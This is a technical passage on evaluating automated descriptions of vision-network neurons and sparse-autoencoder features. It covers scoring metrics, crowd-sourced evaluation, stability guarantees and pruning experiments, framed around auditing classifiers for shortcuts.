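$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{pictures that show the concept and activate the neuron}}{\text{all pictures that show the concept}}$$

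(BERTScore has a precision and a recall as well, but those compare words, and these count pictures.)

The table scores four descriptions of a neuron that fires for grass near animals, an example from MILAN. The counts are invented and assume that the neuron fires for 20 of 1,000 pictures. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 pictures for which the presence or absence of the described concept correctly predicts whether the neuron fires. Correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

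| Description | Pictures that show it | Of these, activate the neuron | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grass" | 100 | 18 | 90% | 18% | 0.18 | 91.6% | 0.38 |
| "grass near animals" | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 0.67 | 99.2% | 0.80 |
| "goats on grass" | 5 | 5 | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0.50 |
| "submarines" | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 98.0% | – |

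A rater who sees only the pictures that activate the neuron measures recall, and would rank "grass" above the correct description, "grass near animals", because the rater never sees the 82 pictures of grass that don't activate the neuron. Precision has the opposite bias and ranks "goats on grass" first, although that description misses three quarters of the neuron's activity. The top of the accuracy ranking is sensible, but "submarines" scores 98.0%, higher than "grass", because almost no pictures activate the neuron and almost none fit the description. Intersection over union and correlation both rank "grass near animals" well ahead of the others.

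For the auditor of the farm-animal classifier, low precision is the dangerous error, because she would report that the classifier has a general grass detector when the neuron responds only to grass with an animal on it. If precision is high but recall is low, she would miss most of what the neuron does. This often happens when a neuron responds to several unrelated things and the description covers only one.

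### Which scores can tell a good description from a bad one

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this reasoning into two tests and applied them to 18 scores that researchers use, or could use, to evaluate descriptions. Both tests start from the correct concept for a neuron and a list of which pictures show it.

1. In the missing-labels test, they delete each picture from the list with a probability of one half. The concept becomes too narrow, as if "animal" had shrunk to a random half of all animals.

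2. In the extra-labels test, they add random pictures until the list is about twice as long. The concept becomes too broad.

A usable score should fall in both cases. Every score was normalised to run from 0 to 1, and a fall counted only if it exceeded 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. This requirement applied both to real neurons from vision and language models and to simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives results for the real neurons.

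| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation, with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random pictures | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
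| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Most failures involve rare concepts. In the simulations, when a neuron fired for more than 10% of pictures, every score except recall passed the extra-labels test. For neurons that fire rarely, several scores hardly changed when the researchers doubled the list, for much the same reason that "submarines" scored 98.0% above. Even correlation fails when researchers compute it on a sample split evenly between the neuron's strongest pictures and random ones. That shortcut saves money, but it brings the result closer to recall.

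Pointwise mutual information passed with some settings but not others, and it often failed to detect that a concept was too broad when tested on the real neurons. This borderline result is relevant to CLIP-Dissect, which chooses its labels with a related score.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, and random label changes may not resemble real mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random additions and got essentially the same results. They also measured how reliably each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons with a known meaning, such as output neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, intersection over union and F1 both scored 0.81, and recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but it is very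 sensitive to a neuron's average activation, so correlation is the safer choice.

Tests on generated pictures, which Describe-and-Dissect, LINE and some interpretability agents use, have a related weakness in that they favour descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron that fires for all cats is tested on ten generated pictures of black cats, the description "black cat" looks excellent. The test does not reveal that the neuron fires for other cats too, because nobody has labelled which of the remaining pictures show black cats. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on such tests alone.

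### Asking people about more than the strongest pictures

To calculate a correlation, someone has to decide whether each picture in the probing dataset shows the concept. With three raters per picture, this would cost about $600 per description. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces the cost to 72 cents.

They first used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to guess which pictures show the concept. They then drew 90 pictures per description, favouring those that looked informative based on the guesses and the activations, and weighted the answers so that this selection didn't bias the estimate. Purely random selection would waste most of the money, because a small random sample may contain no examples of a rare concept.

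The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes, at a rate of about 13% in a trial on neurons with clear concepts. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 pictures, a rater with that error rate will miss one or two of them and wrongly select about 129 others. The researchers used Bayes's rule to take this into account. If the concept has a prior probability of 1% in any picture and two raters both select the picture, the probability that it really shows the concept is

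$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2} \approx 0.31$$

A second version of the analysis replaces the fixed 1% with SigLIP's guess for each picture. The final version of *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) estimates that the two techniques together cut costs by a factor of about 40. The 2025 version estimated a factor of about 150.

The comparison covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Each method had to describe a neuron with a single concept, although Linear Explanations normally uses a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. INVERT chooses among class names. The table gives average correlations from the 2025 version.

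| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead should be read with caution. The version tested uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, and SigLIP also helped select the pictures and, in two columns, determine the labels. With the fixed prior, the gap to second place is 0.02 on the ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the transformer, and the standard errors are between 0.011 and 0.018. Two of the study's researchers also created Linear Explanations.

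More surprisingly, the two methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, didn't beat a program that picks one word from a list. The researchers suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions narrow, and that the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. The raters were not experts, so the test may also favour simple descriptions over specialised ones.

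MILAN didn't reach the human evaluation. Oikarinen and colleagues first scored eight methods with SigLIP in place of people to decide which were worth paying raters to assess. MILAN came last on both networks, with a correlation of 0.092 on the ResNet-50 and 0.019 on the transformer. Network Dissection, which MILAN had clearly beaten on BERTScore, reached 0.124 and 0.034. The transformer result is a little unfair to both methods, because they are designed to use a map of where the neuron is active, and the transformer's neurons here give only one number per picture. Both had their normal input on the ResNet-50. SigLIP's scores are an imperfect substitute for human ratings, but its top two methods on the ResNet-50, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, were also the raters' top two when the analysis included SigLIP's guesses.

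All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.24 means that the description accounts for about 6% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Raters' mistakes lower the figures, and so does the limit of one concept per neuron. When Linear Explanations could combine concepts, its SigLIP score on the transformer rose from 0.30 to 0.35. Even so, a one-phrase description leaves most of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained.

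### What a statistical guarantee covers

A description can also score well on one set of pictures by luck. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculate how large this effect can be. They treat labelling a neuron as the reverse of training a classifier, since the goal is to find a concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. This lets them reuse the mathematics used to predict how well a classifier will do on new data.

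Their first theorem makes two assumptions: that the list of possible concepts is finite, and that somebody drew the probing pictures independently from the population of interest. For accuracy, with $n$ pictures and $|C|$ concepts, the measured score of every concept then lies within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The concept with the highest measured score is therefore at most $2r$ worse than the best one on the list.

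With 10,000 pictures, CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 words and a probability of 95%, $r$ is 0.026. A longer list increases $r$ only slightly, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of the list's length. But the useless description "submarines" had an accuracy of 98.0%, only two points short of perfect, so a guarantee to within a few percentage points does little to distinguish good descriptions from useless ones.

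The guarantee is weaker for better scoring methods. With intersection over union, $n$ counts only the pictures that show the concept or activate the neuron. If 600 of the 10,000 pictures do, $r$ grows to 0.11, so the chosen concept could be up to 0.21 worse than the best. INVERT's score is the chance that a picture with the concept activates the neuron more than one without it. For a concept that appears in one picture in 1,000, the bound for this score is about 32 times as wide as for accuracy, so it is useless at this sample size. Simulations by Yan and colleagues confirmed that this score converges slowly for rare concepts, and shortcuts may well involve rare concepts. An auditor who suspects that a shortcut involves a rare concept should collect more pictures of that concept instead of more pictures in general.

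The guarantee also takes the concept labels as given. If CLIP wrongly labels a picture as showing grass, adding more pictures won't correct the mistake. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different population either, so a result from photographs of pastures may not hold for photographs of beaches. The guarantee that the chosen concept is nearly the best doesn't apply to MILAN, because MILAN doesn't choose its phrase by maximising a similarity score over the probing pictures.

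Yan and colleagues also propose a way to find out how much a label depends on the particular pictures in the dataset:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset at random, with replacement, so that some pictures appear twice and others not at all.

2. Label the neuron again with the new dataset.

3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label comes up.

4. Report the most frequent labels, adding one at a time until together they cover at least 95 of the 100 runs.

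The auditor gets a short list instead of a single word. A second theorem gives a minimum probability that the list contains the right concept, provided that the concept is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some fixed margin. This minimum depends on $p$, an upper limit on the chance that a single run picks the wrong label. For a list that covers exactly 95 runs, the minimum is 99.7% if $p$ is 1%, but only 44% if $p$ is 5%. The margin is hard to achieve when the candidates are common English words, since "grass", "lawn" and "meadow" fit nearly the same pictures. Requiring the right concept to be among the candidates is a bigger problem for an audit, because they may not include an unexpected shortcut.

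When Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because it uses where in each picture the activity occurs. CLIP-Dissect's labels were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but it sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection missed. Repeating the labelling 100 times is practical with a fast method, but with LINE, at nearly seven minutes per run, it would take more than 11 hours for one neuron.

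### Different pictures, different descriptions

Resampling can't reveal a problem that affects the whole dataset. If every picture of grass also contains an animal, all 100 resampled datasets will have the same flaw, and the labels may agree perfectly. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different probing datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model. CLIP-Dissect's results on output neurons give an idea of the size of the effect. With the same network and the same 20,000 words, the labels' similarity to the true class names was 0.53 with ImageNet pictures, 0.39 with Broden and 0.37 with the small pictures of CIFAR-100.

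Much smaller changes to the probing pictures can also alter the descriptions. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to every probing picture and redescribed the neurons of VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, trained on Places365. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, MILAN's descriptions changed for 28.7% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, compared with 6.1% for Network Dissection's labels. At 0.05, the figures were 41.8% and 17.6%, although the researchers report that the pictures still looked unchanged. Earlier layers were more stable.

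A MILAN description counted as changed if its BERTScore against the original was 0.642 or less. The researchers chose this cutoff to balance false alarms and missed changes in their sample of 500 pairs, so the overall percentage is probably about right, though the verdict on a particular neuron may be wrong. The methods may differ partly because of how many pictures they use. MILAN relies on the 15 that activate a neuron most strongly, and a little noise can change which pictures those are, while Network Dissection adds up overlaps over the whole dataset. The experiment covers one network, so the exact percentages may not apply to others. But the test takes few resources, and an auditor can run it on her own model before she trusts a description.

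Deliberately altering the probing pictures can change far more descriptions than adding random noise does. An auditor should therefore choose her own probing data rather than accept a set from the company whose model she is checking. She should also keep some of her pictures out of the probing set and use them to test each description.

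## Is a single neuron the right thing to describe?

The low correlations between descriptions and activations may not be entirely due to the programs. A short phrase can describe a neuron well only if the neuron responds to one thing, and many neurons respond to several. Many neurons can also jointly represent one concept, in which case the concept's name doesn't accurately describe any one of them. One way around both problems is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, that turns a layer's activations into a longer list of features, and to describe those features instead of the neurons.

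### Dog faces and cupcakes

One neuron in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description of it left out the cupcakes. The researchers call such objects perceptually similar but fundamentally different, so the neuron may detect a shared look that has no common name. Whether or not it does, an auditor who reads only about dogs will conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with food.

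The researchers also looked for mixed neurons automatically. They turned the words of each description into vectors and scored the description by the largest distance between any two of those vectors. This works only if MILAN's description includes both meanings, which it did not for the cupcakes. In ablation tests, high-scoring neurons contributed relatively little to overall accuracy, but the researchers suspected these neurons made the classifier easier to fool.

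The researchers tested this on one neuron in ResNet18, a small convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. MILAN's description of the neuron mentioned both animals and vehicles. The neuron feeds directly into the final layer, where its weights strongly influence the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They cut the central object out of photographs that contained something the neuron detects and pasted it into three photographs that didn't. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the classifier labeled the picture "amphibian".

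The researchers interpret this as a vehicle triggering an animal class, but ImageNet's full name for the class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and it stands for vehicles that can drive into water. The classifier therefore probably confused two kinds of vehicle. The example still shows that a crudely pasted object can override the rest of a picture, but it is poor evidence that a vehicle can be mistaken for an animal. It also involves only one hand-picked neuron, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The researchers didn't switch the neuron off to check that the classifier's answer depended on it.

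The weights are better evidence of mixing, since the same neuron influences the scores for both hermit crabs and jeeps. If an auditor deletes the neuron because the classifier relies on vehicles when it shouldn't, she will also change how the classifier recognises hermit crabs.

### When no neuron is the grass neuron

A common explanation for mixed neurons is the superposition hypothesis. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises it as the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same idea geometrically, with a concept corresponding to a direction in the space of activations. A direction assigns a weight $w_i$ to each neuron, and the strength of the concept in a picture is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i a_i$ of the activations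 $a_i$.

The invented example below has three neurons, and every weight is 1.

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wire fence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ploughed field | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The next layer can detect grass perfectly by checking whether the sum exceeds 1.5. But each neuron fires most strongly for something else, so a program that describes each neuron from the pictures that activate it most would label the three "green objects", "thin lines" and "open fields". These descriptions are reasonable, but an auditor who searches them for "grass" finds nothing, even though the classifier may rely heavily on grass.

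Deleting neurons doesn't work well here either. If she sets neuron A to zero, the sum for grass falls to 1.2 and the next layer no longer detects grass. The classifier also loses its detector of green objects, which it may need to recognize frogs or limes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover such directions without labels. Researchers leave the classifier unchanged, record one layer's activations for many pictures and train the SAE to rewrite them. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the standard form. For a list of activations $v$, the SAE computes

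$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b$$

The first formula is the encoder. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for every feature, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds everything up to get a reconstruction $\hat v$ of the original. Training adjusts the weights and the offset $b$ to minimise

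$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, so it favours explanations that use few features.

In the grass example, with $b=0$ and directions of length one, the SAE could reconstruct the grass picture with three features, one per neuron, each with an activation of 0.6, for a total of 1.8. It could also use one feature that points equally towards all three neurons, with an activation of $0.6\sqrt{3} \approx 1.04$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single grass feature has the lower penalty. If the SAE also keeps features for green objects, thin lines and open fields, it needs four features for three neurons. This is why SAEs usually have more features than the layer has neurons.

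The penalty makes every feature too weak and removes faint ones entirely. If reconstructing a picture requires one feature at strength $s$, the SAE chooses the activation $z$ that minimises $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$. The best value is $z = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) mentions this suppression of weak features as a drawback of the early SAEs. Top-k SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest activations.

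### Do the features represent single concepts?

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the image network of CLIP and scored each feature by how similar the pictures that activate it are to each other. They measured similarity with a separate network, DINOv2, and averaged it over all pairs of pictures, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activate the feature strongly. The table shows results for the last layer with $K=20$ and Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the activations on their own. The last column gives the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

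| What they scored | Number | Average score | Best score | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs of the layer | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| SAE features | 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8% |
| SAE features | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| SAE features | 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2% |

The SAE features score far higher than the original outputs, even when there are equally many of both. But the comparison is probably unfair to the original outputs. These vary over all pictures, so a typical activation may be around 0.5 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. In a set of 50,000 pictures, the 15 strongest then form only 105 of about 1.25 billion pairs and have almost no effect on the average. This would explain why the original outputs have nearly the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. An SAE feature is zero for most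 pictures, so its score depends only on the few that activate it. The original outputs also aren't neurons in the usual sense for a transformer, where the word means the hidden units of a fully connected network.

The advantage also depends on the layer and the model used to measure similarity. In layer 11, the average rises only from 0.01 to between 0.03 and 0.05. With CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the similarity model, the last-layer average rises from 0.48 to between 0.54 and 0.62.

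People broadly agree with the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 online workers pairs of picture sets, each containing the 16 pictures that most activated one unit, and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores were closest to 94% when they differed most. This supports the score as a measure of similarity, but it doesn't show that the features are easier to describe, because similar pictures can still share several things, such as a cow and the grass under it.

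Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used a test that can separate the two. They generated pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute, then checked whether the feature that had been matched to that attribute changed in the expected direction while other features stayed the same. For SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, they found that those with more features can do worse on this test. A larger SAE therefore doesn't necessarily give an auditor clearer features.

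### Describing features with the same programs

Like a neuron, a feature has an activation for every picture, so the same kinds of program can describe it. The 2022 MILAN paper predicted this, because MILAN needs only a way to find the inputs that most activate a direction.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, described features from SAEs with 8,192 features each. The SAEs came from the image networks of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two language models that accept pictures. The researchers compared three ways of getting a description:

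1. Show the language model the five pictures that most activate the feature, and mark the active regions.
2. Show it a blank white picture, add the feature's direction to the image network's activations, and ask what it sees. This is called steering.
3. Do both at once.

To test a description, they generated pictures from it and measured how often a generated picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing would score 0.50. For Gemma 3, steering alone scored 0.68, the top pictures with a heat map of the active regions scored 0.79, and combining the two methods scored 0.84. The InternVL3 scores were 0.66, 0.78 and 0.83. These scores are well above chance, but tests on generated pictures favour narrow descriptions. The experiment also compares methods of description rather than features with neurons, so it doesn't show how much easier features are to describe than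 neurons.

The top-picture method had a better average score than steering, but among the features the researchers inspected, it made more of the mistakes that matter most in an audit for background shortcuts. These were the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in locating the active region. With heat maps, the top-picture method described an animal instead of the background in 125 of the 300 cases for each model. For one feature, it gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a cluster of thin branches with dark berries. When the researchers blacked out the inactive regions, the number fell to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for InternVL3, but the average score on generated pictures also fell. The 300 features aren't a random sample, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the mistake is overall.

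Steering could help an auditor catch these mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions from top pictures tended to be better when steering gave a similar description, so the auditor could first check cases where the two descriptions differ. But steering requires a language model that already works with the image network, and an ordinary classifier doesn't have one.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the top pictures for an SAE feature may also mislead when the feature doesn't correspond to a particular place in the picture. Even a feature with a clear description may have no effect on the classifier's answer. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis that researchers must test by changing the feature. Researchers can use such tests to check whether deleting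 SAE features removes a shortcut.

### What the extra features cost

Even with 49,152 features, the SAE in the table above fails to reproduce about a fifth of the layer's variation. Stricter sparsity makes the features more focused but reduces the share reproduced, which with 768 features falls from 74.9% at $K=50$ to 31.3% at $K=1$. If the shortcut is in the missing part, no description of the features can reveal it.

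The percentage alone doesn't show how serious the loss is, because the classifier may use only some of the missing variation. An auditor can check by feeding the reconstruction through the classifier's remaining layers and comparing the outputs with the original ones. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to fine-tune its SAEs so that the features preserve the information the classifier uses.

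A second training run can also produce different features. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the features, so feature 4,012 may mean grass in one run and something unrelated in the next. Different sets of features may also reconstruct the activations about equally well, so even a search for matching directions may not pair them all. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, compared features before and after a language model learned to use pictures. They started the second SAE from the weights of the first and checked that the features still matched. An auditor who reports a feature should keep the exact SAE that produced it, and could train another to see whether a similar feature appears.

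The number of descriptions grows as well. Describing 49,152 features would take about 49 minutes with CLIP-Dissect, at 0.06 seconds each, but 234 days with LINE, at 411 seconds each. Having people check the descriptions at 72 cents each would cost about $35,400, compared with $553 for the layer's 768 original outputs. Auditing several layers would increase the total further, because each layer needs its own SAE. Batra and colleagues use SAEs on many layers on the language side of their models, with a total of about 416,000 features for one model and one million for another.

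Many of these descriptions would be redundant. Stammer and colleagues point out that large SAEs produce duplicate features and split concepts into narrower ones. A grass feature might become separate features for mown lawns and tall meadow grass. An auditor who deleted only one of them would leave the other in place, and she would have much the same problem if several neurons shared the concept.

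Stammer and colleagues therefore choose the features before naming them. Their method repeatedly adds the feature that best explains the remaining difference from the original classifier's outputs. Across six image datasets, an average of 145 features came within 0.4 percentage points of the original's accuracy. If the original uses a shortcut, the selected features should reproduce it, as an auditor would want, provided that the SAE contains the relevant feature. With so few features, it is practical to name them with an agent such as MAIA and have a person check each name. Stammer and colleagues leave verifying MAIA's names to future work.

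## Do descriptions show which features a classifier depends on?

To find out which kinds of feature a classifier uses, the MILAN study sorted its neurons by the wording of their descriptions, deleted them in that order and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Deleting neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives reduced accuracy faster than deleting neurons at random. But most of those neurons are in the early layers, where deletions probably do more damage whatever the neurons respond to. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the layer.

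### Deleting neurons by the wording of their descriptions

The researchers used a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They described the output channels of its first convolutional layer and of the four blocks of layers that follow, 1,024 neurons in total. They then computed seven scores from each description:

- the number of nouns, of verbs, of prepositions and of adjectives (four separate scores)
- the length of the description
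- the depth of its parse tree, a diagram of how the words depend on each other, as a rough measure of complexity
- the largest distance between the vectors of any two of its words, the score that the researchers also used to find mixed neurons

For each score, they deleted the highest-scoring neurons first, 2% (about 20 neurons) at a time, and measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images after every step. For comparison, they also deleted neurons in five random orders.

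*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that accuracy fell faster when the researchers started by deleting neurons whose descriptions were rich in adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted neurons at random. They took adjectives as a sign that a neuron detects attributes, such as colour, and prepositions as a sign that it detects relations, such as one thing on top of another. Accuracy fell substantially less than with random deletion when they started with neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't state the size of the gaps.

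The scores partly reflect how MILAN words its descriptions. In the tests on held-out networks, adjectives made up 19.8% of MILAN's words but only 9.4% of the annotators' words. For one neuron in DINO, MILAN repeated "text on a sign" several times in a row, and a count of prepositions would include every "on". In the ResNet18 experiment, one of the descriptions with the most adjectives was garbled. Random errors like these would make the groups of neurons more alike, so they can't explain why accuracy fell faster for some groups than for others, but the neurons' positions in the network can.

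### Early layers have fewer neurons

The researchers note that descriptions with many adjectives are most common in early layers, those with many prepositions in middle layers, and those with dissimilar words in late layers. But their random deletion orders draw from the whole network, and the paper describes no comparison within a layer. To show why this matters, the table lists the calculated effect of one step of 20 deletions on each part of the network.

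| Part of ResNet18 | Neurons | Average number lost if the 20 are random | Share lost if all 20 are in this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 64 | 1.25 | 31% |
| Block 1 | 64 | 1.25 | 31% |
| Block 2 | 128 | 2.5 | 16% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 5 | 8% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 10 | 4% |

Deleting neurons from the first layer onwards, without using the descriptions, would remove the whole first layer after four steps. Every image passes through that layer, so the classifier would then give the same answer for all of them and be right once in 1,000. Starting from the last block would probably do less damage than random deletion at first, because that block has so many neurons.

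The results for adjectives and for dissimilar words are therefore expected from the layers alone. The result for prepositions is a little harder to explain this way, although the middle layers are also smaller than the last block, which accounts for half of the random deletions. The descriptions may still contain useful information about importance. To find out, the researchers would have to compare each group with random neurons from the same layers, in the same numbers.

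Bai and colleagues made a comparison closer to this when they tested Describe-and-Dissect on Tile2Vec, a modified ResNet-18 that turns aerial photographs of land into vectors. A separate classifier predicts the land cover from each vector. In each layer, they pruned (deleted) the neurons whose descriptions didn't resemble those of any other neuron. Without pruning, the classifier's accuracy was 71.63%.

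| Layer | Share of neurons pruned | Accuracy after random pruning | Accuracy after pruning by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.44% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 26.95% | 66.6% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 50.78% | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 56.64% | 56.0% | 60.5% |

Pruning by description did less damage than random pruning in all five layers. This is better evidence than the MILAN experiment provides that a neuron's description is related to its importance, although the paper gives no spread for the random results. The pruning criterion only shows that a neuron's description is unusual, though Bai and colleagues call the pruned neurons uninterpretable. If a network had a single neuron that detected watermarks, the method could prune it as uninterpretable even though its description was clear. An auditor looking for an unexpected shortcut would want to examine such a neuron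 first.

### "Fishing" neurons in a classifier of satellite pictures

The MILAN experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which hardly changed in the ski-resort example even though accuracy on one class fell sharply. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of validation images, so getting every image in one class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues measured the effect of deletion on each class separately.

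In one experiment, researchers described the neurons in layer 4 of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures with ten kinds of land cover. They then found the most common words in the descriptions and pruned the neurons that shared them. "Fishing" appeared in the descriptions of 853 of the layer's 2,048 neurons (41.65%), and pruning all of them left every class's accuracy the same to two decimal places. "Pink" and "purple" appeared in the descriptions of 609 neurons (29.74%), and pruning those had a large effect.

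| Class | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy without "pink" and "purple" neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Annual crop | 95.00% | 88.33% |
| River | 92.80% | 76.00% |
| Highway | 96.00% | 62.00% |
| Permanent crop | 90.80% | 18.80% |
| Forest | 98.00% | 0% |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 93.67% | 0% |
| Industrial | 96.80% | 0% |
| Pasture | 91.50% | 0% |
| Residential | 98.67% | 0% |
| Sea or lake | 97.33% | 0% |
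| Average | 95.26% | 24.33% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the "fishing" neurons are irrelevant to the task, and they may well be right. Wrong descriptions can't fully explain why the neurons would be irrelevant, because deleting a neuron has the same effect however it is described. If the neurons had contributed even slightly, deleting 853 of them should have changed at least a few answers. The simplest explanation is that they output zero, or almost zero, for satellite pictures.

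The neurons could still have received the label "fishing", because the probing dataset also included ImageNet and Broden. Some may respond to photographs of fishing that the classifier never encounters in use. Others may be inactive for every picture. All pictures then tie for the strongest activation, and a program that breaks ties by storage order would choose the same pictures for each inactive neuron. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish that people often photograph in an angler's hands, so these ties could have produced the label. This is only a guess, but anyone with the network could check it by recording the neurons' activations on EuroSAT and ImageNet pictures separately. An auditor should do this before interpreting a description, because a description of an inactive neuron is meaningless.

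The result for "pink" and "purple" is also less clear than it looks, because the paper reports no random pruning for this network. If the "fishing" neurons are inactive and the two groups don't overlap, the 609 neurons are 51% of the rest. Deleting half of a layer's working neurons might ruin the classifier regardless of what they respond to.

The differences between classes are hard to interpret too. Bai and colleagues conclude that "pink" and "purple" are spuriously correlated with the six classes that fell to 0%, and more weakly with annual crop, highway and river. But a damaged classifier may assign the same few labels to almost every picture. When the researchers pruned Tile2Vec completely, it labelled every picture "tomatoes" and still scored 35.96%, because about 35% of the pictures showed tomatoes. Similarly, the EuroSAT classifier may have kept 88.33% on annual crops by labelling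 far too many pictures "annual crop". A table of the labels it assigned to each class would show whether it did. Even if the classifier depends on these neurons, colour may be a legitimate clue to land cover, so the dependence isn't necessarily a shortcut.

### Two neurons that each score zero

The simplest measure of a single neuron's importance is the accuracy of the classifier $f$ before deletion minus its accuracy afterwards:

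$$I_i = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_{a_i = 0})$$

Here $a_i = 0$ means the output of neuron $i$ is set to zero for every picture. MILAN's creators used this score to decide the order in which to delete neurons that respond to text.

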